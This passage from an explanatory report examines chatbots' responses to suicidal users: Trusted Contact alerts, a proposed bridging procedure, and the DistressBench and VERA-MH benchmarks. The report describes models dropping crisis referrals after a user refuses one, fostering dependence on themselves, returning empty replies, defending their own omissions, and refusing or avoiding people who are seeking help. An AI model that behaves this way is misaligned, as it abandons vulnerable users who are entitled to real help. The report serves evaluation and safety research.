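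A more basic limit is that the user needs to have someone they trust. Someone who feels that everyone has ignored them may have no one to nominate. Others confide in a chatbot because they don't want to burden their friends, and they may be reluctant to sign a friend up for alerts. But an alert could help people who want a friend to know and can't bring themselves to start the conversation. Wilcox would prefer that companies work with services such as 988, so that a trained person could join the conversation directly. This would help people with no one to nominate, but it would require far more trained staff than Trusted Contact does.

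### Why a human has to check the alerts

Suicidal conversations are a small share of all conversations with ChatGPT, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not at risk. The accuracy figures in the following example are invented and do not describe OpenAI's actual detector. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are at risk, the same proportion (0.15%) as in OpenAI's weekly estimate. Suppose also that the detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people at risk, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged.

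| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flagged users are at risk. If the detector sent alerts by itself, it would frighten more than seven friends or relatives with false alarms for every one it alerted to a real danger. Contacts who had received a false alarm might take the next alert less seriously, and users would have good reason to leave the program.

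Human review can remove most of these errors. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false ones, they would send 1,215 correct alerts and about 500 mistaken ones, so roughly 71% of alerts would be correct. But they would dismiss 135 people who were at risk, in addition to the 150 the detector had already missed.

A stricter detector would also produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss more people. Koko's software was usually right about the posts it flagged, but it missed more than a third of the crisis posts in a test. The share of enrolled users who are at risk matters just as much. If that share were 1.5% instead of 0.15%, about 58% of the flags from the detector in the example would be correct before human review. People who have struggled with suicidal thoughts have more reason than others to sign up, so Trusted Contact may well have this advantage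 over a system that covers every user.

Review also takes a lot of work. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had enrolled and had the same risk as in the table, the detector would flag about 102,000 people a week. Checking their conversations at five minutes each would take about 8,500 hours, the full-time work of more than 200 people. To meet the one-hour target, enough of them would have to be on duty at night and on weekends. Since OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, either far fewer people have enrolled or the company's detector flags a much smaller share of them.

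Human review protects trusted contacts from false alarms better than it protects users. ChatGPT warns the user as soon as it flags a conversation, before a reviewer has looked at it. In the example, 9,985 people who are not at risk, some of them perhaps writing a sad story or grieving for someone else, would learn that a friend might soon get an alert about them. Some would be annoyed, and some might avoid the subject later, even when they were in danger. OpenAI could wait to warn users until a reviewer had confirmed the concern, but then strangers would read private conversations about suicide without the users' knowledge, and people in danger would lose up to an hour in which they might have contacted their friend themselves. The early warning therefore seems better, provided its wording is gentle enough for the many people who will get it by mistake.

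## A chatbot as a bridge to human help: the proposed procedure

Trusted Contact helps only people who have set it up in advance. For everyone else, the handoff depends on what the chatbot writes during the conversation. In March 2026, Benjamin Kaveladze and colleagues proposed a different way to write these responses. They argue that some chatbots respond to a crisis mainly in ways that protect their developers, for instance by giving a standard hotline referral and refusing to help further. This may harm people who have no other help at that moment and make them less willing to seek help again.

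The proposed procedure models the chatbot on a trained community helper, such as a teacher or coach who is not a clinician but has learned how to respond to a person in crisis. The chatbot would ask directly about suicide, stay engaged before and during a referral, and choose the next step with the user. It would offer help with a safety plan or a practice call to a crisis line, and tell the user what it can't do.

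The authors have ties to Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and to LivingWorks, which sells the ASIST course. Microsoft would benefit if regulators accepted longer crisis conversations with chatbots, and LivingWorks would benefit if its kind of training became the standard. Another reason for caution is that, as Nepal and colleagues point out, programs that promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes toward getting help but have not, on average, made them more likely to get it.

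### What people did after talking to a chatbot

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 US adults about the most memorable time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Kaveladze is one of the ten authors, and five others work for Microsoft, so the study is not independent support for the proposal.

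After the conversation, 60% of respondents took a step the researchers counted as positive. Of all respondents, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated with this advice and went to bed without calling.

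The 60% probably makes chatbots look better than they are. The researchers recruited through Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and people whose chatbot had made things much worse may have been less likely to volunteer. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so someone who called their therapist in the morning might have done so anyway. The helpline result is also uncertain, because with 53 people the true share could be as high as about 7%. But it is consistent with the ResourceBot study, in which nobody reported using a crisis service after a prompt.

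Respondents' reasons for choosing a chatbot are more useful to designers. A third feared that people would judge them, about as many had no access to a professional or friend at the time, and 26% did not want to be a burden. In 40% of cases, the crisis began with a distressing event in a relationship. One person's only source of support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. A chatbot that advised such a user to talk to someone close could send them back to the cause of the crisis.

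Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many users are not yet ready to act on a referral. They recommend *bridge conversations*, in which the chatbot helps the user work out whom to contact and what to say. They accept that this may not suit someone who needs help immediately, but do not settle how a chatbot would identify such a person.

### Which findings about counselors carry over

Findings about a person's circumstances should carry over to chatbots fairly well. Whether the person is talking to a counselor or a chatbot, someone with a therapist has a provider to go back to, and a teenager who fears their parents' reaction will hesitate to tell them.

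Findings about the relationship between counselor and caller are less certain to apply to chatbots. A counselor may be warmer partly because a call is already going well, whereas a chatbot can be equally warm to everyone, so its warmth might not be associated with improvement. A counselor's concern may also help because the counselor has chosen to give their time. On the other hand, one of Ajmani's respondents wanted to talk to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden", and such people may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a counselor.

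Chatbot users also differ from people who contact crisis lines, so follow-through rates from crisis lines may overestimate how many chatbot users would follow through, even if the chatbot does everything a good counselor would.

### The procedure, step by step

The steps below combine the proposal with findings from crisis lines, and nobody has tested the whole procedure. *Experimental* support means researchers randomized something close to the step. *Correlational* support means the step was associated with better results. *Analogy* means the step copies crisis line practice or follows from general reasoning, without evidence that it improves outcomes.

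1. Acknowledge what the user has said, then ask whether they are thinking of suicide now and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counselors at 988 must ask about both, and Gould's research indicates that asking doesn't plant the idea. The answers show how urgent the danger is. *Support: analogy.*
2. If an attempt is under way or seems close, put emergency help first. Give the emergency number for the user's country, ask who is nearby, and keep replying. This follows the 988 practice of supporting callers until help arrives. *Support: analogy.*
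3. Otherwise, offer a crisis line that the user can text as well as call, and continue the conversation. Explain that the user is talking to a machine that can't come to them. People in the ResourceBot study preferred texting to calling by about four to one, though a preference is not an outcome. *Support: analogy.*
4. Listen before making further suggestions, and help the user put their thoughts in order. In crisis chats that ended well, counselors mostly listened at first and then moved gradually to problem solving. *Support: correlational.*
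5. Ask whether the user already has a therapist or doctor, and whether they would want to go back. Suicidal Lifeline callers were far more likely to go back to a provider they knew than to try a new one. *Support: correlational.*
6. Agree on one contact the user could realistically make today, and ask whether that person is safe to talk to. Lifeline callers gave better ratings to calls in which the counselor worked on the problem with them. *Support: correlational.*
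7. Ask what stands in the way, and give a truthful answer to that reason. Barrier reduction raised reported use of crisis services on Koko, but the Dutch trial found no increase in people choosing the helpline. *Support: experimental, with mixed results.*
8. Help the user make contact and stay until someone answers. The chatbot could draft a first message or keep the conversation open while the user texts a crisis line, much as a 911 operator stays on the line during a warm transfer. *Support: analogy.*
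9. Never claim that a person is joining, that an alert has gone out or that a transfer has happened unless the software has confirmed it. In a warm transfer, the first helper knows that the next one has taken over. *Support: analogy.*
10. Write a short safety plan together and, if the user agrees, check back within a few days. Hospital patients who got a plan and follow-up calls had less suicidal behavior than patients elsewhere, though the veterans who got cards had no fewer attempts than earlier callers. *Support: correlational.*

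The order of the steps is a judgment call, and few conversations would need all of them. A user who is ready to text a crisis line at step 3 should do so without first answering questions about their therapist.

Survey data from chatbot users also give the sixth step some support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, users had higher odds of having contacted someone they trusted if their chatbot had more often suggested a friend, relative or peer (odds ratio 2.00). But users with good friends may also mention them more, which gives the chatbot more reason to suggest them. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no clear link with contacting anyone, but 89.1% of users had received such suggestions, which left few others for comparison.

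Some evidence from clinics supports the eighth step. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the Partnership on AI workshop, cites research in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That study took place in a pediatric clinic with mental health services on site. A chatbot can't take someone to a clinician in person, and the primer reports that workshop participants considered the warm handoff from a chatbot largely unsolved.

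A chatbot that offers to stay with someone in crisis has to be able to keep replying, so companies should suspend message limits during a crisis. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes typing a suicidal message into an older version of the chatbot Claude and getting only a message-limit notice in reply.

Current chatbots have most to learn about the seventh step. When simulated users refused a referral in tests by Nepal and colleagues, only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that still urged outside help asked what stood in the way. The researchers suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. How often a chatbot should try again after a refusal is unknown. Asking for the reason once and offering an easier step seems better than repeating the crisis line number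 in every message. If the danger increases, the chatbot should bring up outside help again.

### The same message, answered two ways

In this invented exchange, a user in the United States writes, "I keep thinking about suicide. I don't want to put this on anyone."

A typical cold referral would be: "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. You don't have to go through this alone. Please call or text 988, or reach out to a mental health professional or someone you trust."

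To connect someone with human help, the chatbot could reply, "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking of killing yourself today, or have you done anything to hurt yourself? I'm an AI and can't come to you or send anyone, but you can call or text 988 right now. I can help you write the first message."

In both replies the chatbot gives the number, but in the second it also asks how urgent the situation is. Suppose the user answers that they have no plan to act and haven't hurt themselves. They also say that they see a therapist but haven't told her about the thoughts because she would worry. The chatbot could ask what they think would happen if she knew. If they are afraid of saying it aloud, it could suggest a two-sentence message to send her before the next appointment, and ask whether they would be willing to send it now. It could also ask whom they would contact if the thoughts got stronger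 before she replied.

The chatbot shouldn't promise that the therapist will react well or that she will never involve anyone else. It also shouldn't offer to connect the user with 988 unless it can. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's conversations for NPR, includes this offer in a sample reply in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, an interview with Frances (2025). The reply would be good if the chatbot had a direct connection to 988, but otherwise the offer would be a false promise.

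### Engage, or refer at once?

According to Varadarajan and colleagues, the view in much of the clinical literature is that AI may assist professionals but should not serve as a crisis resource by itself. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Hepburn that language models were not ready to handle people in crisis, though he was talking about older models. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote in early 2026 that Google's policy was for its chatbot Gemini to redirect high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. The best argument for ending the conversation is that safeguards can weaken as it goes on, so each further reply is another chance to do harm.

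Kaveladze and colleagues answer that avoidance also does harm, and Saltz and Leibowicz agree that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in crisis. Whiteside wants chatbots to act as bridges to human help and to push harder for human contact the more distressed the user is. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) expresses horror at how many people discuss suicide with chatbots, but also hope, because chatbots could reach far more people than conventional services do.

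A chatbot can give a crisis line's number immediately and also keep talking, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They mainly disagree about whether a model will stay safe for the rest of the conversation, which will differ between models and may change with each new version. A company that can't show that its model stays safe in long conversations has a good reason to keep them short, but it should still help the user contact the crisis line before ending one.

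Many current chatbots keep talking with the user but stop referring them to human help, which neither side recommends. Of the 17 models that Nepal and colleagues tested, eight dropped the referral at the user's first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The models that dropped it sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. In all five model lines where the researchers compared two versions, the newer version dropped the referral sooner.

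### Could the bridge become the destination?

Ajmani and colleagues themselves warn that a chatbot could replace human contact. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of users said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Users relied on AI more if it acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. These correlations were modest (0.24 to 0.33), and causation could run the other way, since isolated people may seek out a chatbot that behaves like this.

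Defenders of engagement can argue that someone who is alone at three in the morning needs help then, whatever the long-term risk. This is a strong reason to answer the person, but it doesn't justify every kind of answer. In one of the tests, Claude Opus 5 responded to a user's refusal by saying it was there and "not going anywhere". It also asked about safety but dropped the referral. Offering to stay while the user writes to a friend would give the same comfort and still direct the user to another person.

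Ajmani and colleagues suggest that chatbots look for signs of dependence, such as repeated crises combined with avoidance of other people, and gently encourage users to seek other support. This needs care, since a user who came to a chatbot because they felt like a burden may take the encouragement as proof that they are now a burden to the chatbot too.

### Who would be liable?

Kaveladze and colleagues claim that chatbots avoid crisis conversations to limit liability. This is plausible, because a standard referral is easy to document and defend, and some laws require one. Nepal and colleagues note that since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A company whose chatbot does more than refer users takes new risks. If the chatbot helps a user choose a friend to contact and the friend reacts cruelly, the user's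 family could blame the advice.

But OpenAI was sued in the Raine case despite the referrals, and a company that avoids the conversation may be sued for what it failed to do.

Kaveladze and colleagues want developers and regulators to find a better balance between limiting risk and helping users. Legal protection for companies that follow an agreed procedure could encourage them to try. But if companies could get that protection regardless of results, they would merely replace a short script with a longer one. Regulators should protect only companies that measure what happens to users after a handoff.

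### Minors

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that focuses on child safety, opposes any use of chatbots for teenagers' mental health support. Saltz and Leibowicz report that its 2025 assessment, made with Stanford psychiatrists, rated the risk "unacceptable" because chatbots missed warning signs that emerged over several messages. That is a good reason not to offer teenagers a chatbot as a therapist, but developers still have to decide how a chatbot should reply when a teenager mentions suicide while asking for help with homework.

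A parent is often the obvious person to contact, but the krisenchat survey shows some young people are afraid of their parents finding out. A chatbot should ask which adult the teenager would feel safe telling, and it shouldn't assume that home is safe. If the company may alert a parent, the chatbot has to be honest about that. It also can't count on the alert arriving. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures.

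Bridging is even less tested with minors than with adults, because Ajmani and colleagues surveyed nobody under 18. Saltz and Leibowicz say it is unresolved whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should get the same protections, and how a company would reliably know a user's age.

### Privacy

A bridging conversation collects more private information than a referral does, such as the name of a therapist or the reason a user avoids their family. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge this and want companies to store as little as possible, never train models on crisis conversations, and let users delete what they have written. In some countries, suicidal behavior can lead to prosecution, and even in the US someone could lose a job or benefits because of a leak.

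A chatbot can't check back on a plan it has deleted, so a reasonable compromise would be to ask permission to keep only the plan and the time of the next check-in. The chatbot also shouldn't promise confidentiality when company staff may review the conversation. In Varadarajan's survey, users ranked honesty about a chatbot's limits first among seven qualities and emotional warmth last, so being frank about this may reduce trust less than designers fear.

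Koko's experience shows how easily a company can lose that trust. In 2023, it faced criticism for using a language model to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people, allegedly without informed consent. Its co-founder Rob Morris told Hepburn that both senders and recipients had opted in. An essay from the Social Science Research Council argues that using AI to edit a helper's messages can make people feel disrespected and violated, even when the aim is to sound more empathetic. Torous believes deception by one company damages trust in the whole field, which is another reason a chatbot should never pretend to transfer someone to a human.

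### Should a company ever alert emergency services?

Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wants chatbots to be able to alert a human when someone is at high risk (Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*). The Lebanese family suing OpenAI goes further and faults ChatGPT for not alerting emergency services. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported self-harm cases to the police. Whiteside and other suicide prevention experts have urged companies to avoid responses that rely on police or confinement.

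Their concern is realistic. About a fifth of the users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One user worried that if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. If such people expected a chatbot to call the police, some would stop telling it the truth. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) frames the company's decision as one about disclosing private conversations to the state, which is more serious than alerting a friend the user has chosen.

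Suicide is also hard to predict. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A company that sent the police to everyone its software rated as high-risk would therefore mostly send them to people who would have survived without the visit. As with crisis lines, this argument is much weaker when an attempt is under way.

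A defensible rule would let a company request help without consent only if a trained person has read the conversation and concluded that an attempt is in progress. The company would also need to know where the user is and to have explained the policy before any crisis. In less certain cases, it would do better to involve a crisis center, where a counselor can look for a less invasive solution. Whiteside wants chatbot companies to help fund services such as 988 so they have the staff to take direct handoffs. Even then, the counselor would need a way to reach the user, which an anonymous chatbot account may not provide.

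## Benchmarks that score a chatbot's crisis replies

Nobody has tested the whole bridging procedure on people in crisis, but researchers can test parts of it without putting anyone at risk. They write or simulate messages from a suicidal user, let a chatbot answer, and score the answers against a list of what a good reply should contain. A *benchmark* is a set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method.

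Many older benchmarks only check whether the model refused. This makes sense when a user asks for something dangerous, but most people who mention suicidal thoughts are not asking for anything harmful. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that a chatbot that withdraws from such a conversation may discourage the person from seeking further help.

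### How DistressBench works

For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had licensed clinicians and crisis counselors write the user's side of 718 conversations. The researchers work at Scale AI, which evaluates AI models and supplies training data for them. The conversations cover 23 kinds of crisis, including suicide planning, psychosis and grief. In 299 of them the user sends a single message, and in nearly all the others the user sends three. Every model gets the same user messages and writes all the replies itself, but the benchmark scores only the final reply.

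Each conversation has its own list of criteria, averaging about ten per list and totaling 6,901. A criterion describes one thing that a reply either does or doesn't do, such as giving the 988 Lifeline's number. Clinicians weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by how much it matters in that conversation. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

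Three language models then judge whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The score for a conversation is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, and ℓᵢ is 1 if at least two judges consider it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a conversation has these seven criteria, which are invented for illustration:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
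|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the user may be suicidal | 15 | Yes |
| Shows empathy | 12 | Yes |
| Gives the number of the 988 Lifeline | 18 | Yes |
| Suggests calling the sister the user mentioned | 16 | No |
| Offers a step to reduce distress now | 10 | No |
| Avoids shaming the user | 7 | Yes |
| Explains that it is not a clinician | 2 | No |

The weights add up to 80, and the reply earns 52, so it scores 65%. Each model's overall score is its average over three runs of all 718 conversations.

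To check the judges, three clinicians marked replies to 75 of the conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The judges' agreement with the clinicians was higher, at 0.73. This suggests that the judges apply the criteria much as clinicians would, but it doesn't make them better experts, because a majority of three evens out individual mistakes.

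### What 25 models scored

The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians wrote example replies that scored 98.7%, but they could see the criteria as they wrote. Their score shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but it doesn't measure how well a human counselor would do without seeing them.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median model | Best model |
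|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Recognizing the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassionate engagement | Empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| De-escalation | Practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Actionable resources | The right crisis services for the user | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Disclaimers | Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Moralization | Avoiding shaming and condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
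| Harmless response | No dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |

Models did best where they only had to avoid doing something wrong. They were usually kind and harmless, but often didn't suggest anything the user could do about the distress. The very low figure for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the drafting model put a disclaimer into every list it wrote, even when the situation didn't call for one, and leaving out this dimension raises no model's score by more than four percentage points.

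The ranking is less informative than the table. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places when one of the judges was also a Meta model. Rein and colleagues therefore scored the replies again with three judges from other companies, and the order of the top five didn't change. But longer replies also scored higher. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. The adjustment is probably too strong, since adding a crisis line or a safety plan makes any reply longer.

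Still, 747 words take about three minutes to read, which is a lot to ask of someone in crisis. Long lists may have put off Sophie Rottenberg, and Crisis Text Line users saw more concern in messages about as long as their own. Training a model to score well on DistressBench could produce replies that fewer people finish.

Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of its runs. This happened in 34.2% of runs on conversations in which the user's distress escalated, but in only 0.8% of runs on conversations about suicide planning. The pattern suggests a filter that reacted to agitation more than to danger. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to the model's developer or to the service they used to reach the model, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it. A benchmark that counts refusals as safe would have scored all of these empty messages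 as successes.

### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it

DistressBench's central result is that models missed at least one resource action the clinician had asked for in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. These actions included naming a particular crisis service and suggesting a safety step. The figure covers 36,337 conversations across all models and runs. Even the best model had a rate of 15.9%.

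This does not mean that a third of users got no referral. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations with such a miss:

| In the 200 sampled conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help during the conversation | 94.5% |
| A crisis line or emergency service during the conversation | 77.0% |
| No route to human help in the final reply | 18.0% |
| No route adequate to the danger | 8.0% |
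| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

If the other conversations all contained a referral, the final reply offered no route to human help in about 6% of the crises that models recognized, and no reply offered one in about 2%. Most of the 35.3% is incomplete or generic advice. The figure also depends on how many resource actions a clinician listed. If a clinician listed two and a model takes each one 80% of the time, the model will miss at least one in 36% of conversations, assuming the misses are independent.

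Some misses come from the rule that only the final reply counts. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several user messages, the model had offered a route to help earlier but didn't repeat it at the end. A user can scroll up to find a phone number, so the rule is harsh if the referral is recent. It is fairer when the user has rejected the referral and the model has stopped offering one, as many models did in the tests by Nepal and colleagues.

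Rein and colleagues also tested whether models can detect omissions in their own replies. They gave each of 22 models one of its own replies and another reply that met a criterion the first had missed, then asked which was better. Of the lost weight, 85% came from criteria that a model could apply correctly when told about them but that didn't lead it to choose the other reply. When a resource action was missing, models defended the omission as correct in 39.4% of cases.

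This suggests that models often favor a different kind of reply, rather than being unable to write the one clinicians want. But part of this preference was about style. Models preferred the alternative 34.0% of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10.4% when a clinician did. The crisis line evidence doesn't settle which replies are better, because it supports working out a plan with the person more than giving a referral, and that is hard to do in one final reply.

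### VERA-MH and its simulated users

The messages in DistressBench are fixed, so the next one may not answer a model's question about what keeps the user from calling a crisis line. In *VERA-MH* (2026), Belli, Bentley and colleagues at the mental health company Spring Health avoid this by having a second language model play the user. Their benchmark has 100 user profiles that differ in age, suicide risk and willingness to talk about it. Ten have no suicide risk, to catch false alarms. Each conversation can run to 30 turns, but the simulated users can leave sooner if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer, and many did so in apparent frustration.

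Another model then judges the conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. It checks whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. For each of these, the conversation counts as best practice, suboptimal, or having high potential for harm.

In VERA-MH, one serious failure is enough for the worst rating, while in DistressBench a model can make up for omitting a crisis line with points for empathy. VERA-MH's stricter rule is better for safety because a kind reply does not replace a way to reach help. VERA-MH is also closer to the crisis line findings on referrals, since it rates a chatbot higher for addressing the user's reasons for not seeking help and lower for giving an overwhelming list of resources.

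Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the benchmark against human judgment. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three clinicians per conversation. On a scale like the one above, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and the main judge model. Depending on the judge model, the benchmark caught 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. It is therefore good enough to compare chatbots, but it will miss some dangerous conversations.

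In 53.3% of ratings, clinicians judged that these older chatbots had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. US counselors did not ask about suicidal thoughts in a similar share of crisis calls, though the two studies measured different things. About half of the ratings for guiding users to human care were in the worst category. The most common reasons were that the chatbot gave no specific crisis service available at all hours (15.2% of ratings), ignored obstacles to getting help (11.5%), or did not suggest both professional help and a trusted person (10.4%).

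The clinicians disagreed most about this part of the rubric, in 34% of comparisons. All of them worked for Spring Health, so clinicians from elsewhere might have agreed even less. They rated the simulated users' communication as only somewhat realistic, with a median of 3 out of 5, and thought the users were often repetitive. The profiles were meant to vary in how openly users talked about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. This matters because indirect hints are the hardest to detect. The study included no users under 18, and all its authors hold shares in Spring Health.

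Newer results are consistent with those from DistressBench. Rein and colleagues cite a VERA-MH test of ten general-purpose models in which none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. That is far below the median of 70.3% for resources, but VERA-MH's stricter scoring may explain much of the difference. The same weakness still appeared in two benchmarks with different conversations and judges, so it is unlikely to come from the design of either one.

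### Why recognizing suicide risk isn't enough

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested more directly whether a model responds better when told that a message is about suicide. They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm, sometimes adding a label identifying the topic, a response protocol developed by clinicians, or both. A judge model checked whether each reply engaged with the person and whether it contained any of 29 problems, such as inaccurate information or ignoring the person's distress.

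The labels made models refuse less but did not make their replies safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, Llama 3.1 8B refused or avoided engaging 12.9% of the time without labels and 1.2% of the time with them. But the share of its replies with at least one problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The labels could be especially harmful to referrals. When Gemma 3 27B was given the labels on a set of posts from X, the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%, and the errors included support services that were irrelevant or not credible.

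The clinicians' protocol worked much better. It gave models instructions for acknowledging what the person had said, checking their immediate safety and helping them find support. The protocol alone reduced the share of replies with problems in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the protocol and the labels, at most 6.6% of any model's replies had a problem.

Goel and colleagues also compared some models' internal activity when reading ordinary harmful requests with their activity when reading harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide. The difference also predicted which suicidal posts a model would refuse. This suggests that safety training against harmful requests can make a model turn away someone who only wants help. When the researchers suppressed this difference in activity in two models, refusals nearly disappeared, but problems became more common in five of six comparisons.

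The practical lesson for developers is to tell a model what to do in a crisis, since better detection won't be enough. It is less clear how much the protocol would help real users, because it covers some of the same behavior the judge checked, which makes a large improvement easier to get. Most of the models were also small, each gave only one reply, and several rarely refused in the first place.

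### What counts as a pass in developers' own tests

AI developers publish their own safety tests in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the company's safety evaluations. These include long conversations in which no single message reveals the danger of self-harm, and separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI builds its main tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use.

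A reply passes these tests if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. That standard is closer to DistressBench's "harmless response" dimension than to a test of referral. A reply that shows sympathy and gives a hotline number could pass without asking about danger, asking why the user won't call, or suggesting that they contact someone they know. OpenAI says it has taught ChatGPT to guide people toward professional care when appropriate, but a pass doesn't show how well a reply does this.

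Older results from October 2025 show how much the choice of test matters. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the pass rate on difficult conversations about self-harm intent had risen from 87.4% to 93.3% after an update. The same month, according to The Decoder, the company reported that replies in its tests on suicide and self-harm followed its rules 91% of the time, up from 77%. The second improvement was more than twice as large as the first in percentage points.

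The version of the chatbot that a company tests also matters. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs its evaluations of suicide and self-harm conversations without the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. In its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two 2026 models, Anthropic acknowledged that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse, and it dealt with this mostly by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. That can protect people who use Claude there, but other companies building on the same models have to write their own instructions. To judge an app's safety, a parent or regulator would need results for that app, not just for the model inside it.

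### Which crisis line practices the benchmarks cover

Neither DistressBench nor VERA-MH covers everything that crisis lines do to connect people with help.

| Crisis line practice | DistressBench | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Showing empathy | Yes | Yes |
| Asking directly about suicide | Only if a clinician listed it | Yes |
| Working out the next step together | Partly, in the final reply | Partly, as a collaborative style |
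| Asking about obstacles to getting help | Only if a clinician listed it | Yes |
| Going back to a known therapist | Only if a clinician listed it | As part of encouraging professional care |
| Confirming that another helper has taken over | No | No |
| Checking back days later | No | No |

The benchmarks cover the handoff less well than the qualities that callers and texters valued most in counselors. DistressBench's judges score only the last message, so it also can't show whether a model listens first and gradually turns to problem solving, as counselors did in crisis chats that ended well.

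VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text. If a company added a button that opens a chat with a crisis counselor, or a system like Trusted Contact, its score would stay the same. A chatbot that falsely promises to connect the user to a counselor might look helpful, because the judge can't check whether the connection exists. A better test would give the judge a record of what the software did.

Simulated conversations may also exaggerate how often chatbots fail. Stamatis, Hull and colleagues (2026) compared published test sets with more than 20,000 real conversations on a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and failures were far more common in the test sets. Two of the researchers work for the company and have an interest in that result. It is still plausible, because test sets consist mainly of difficult cases. Even rare failures matter when a chatbot has many users.

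### Why a high score doesn't mean that anyone got help

Benchmarks that use simulated users can't show whether a chatbot's replies lead real people to contact a crisis line. For example, two chatbots could both get full marks for giving out the 988 number, even if 20 of every 100 real users contact 988 after talking to the first and only two do after talking to the second. Detecting that difference requires data beyond the reply text, such as confirmed connections to a crisis line.

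The gap between a good reply and a good result can be large. A benchmark could credit ResourceBot for asking about obstacles and responding to them, yet nobody who answered an hour later reported having used a crisis service.

Rein and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict what happens to users. Their conversations are in English, the resource criteria assume US services, and the scores are only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgment. Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those the clinician would not have sent, and clinicians hardly agreed on which replies they would send. The benchmarks are most useful for finding omissions before a model's release, such as a missing crisis line or a failure to ask about suicide. A developer can fix those omissions and raise the score without making users more likely to contact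 someone.

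## How to test whether a handoff reached anyone

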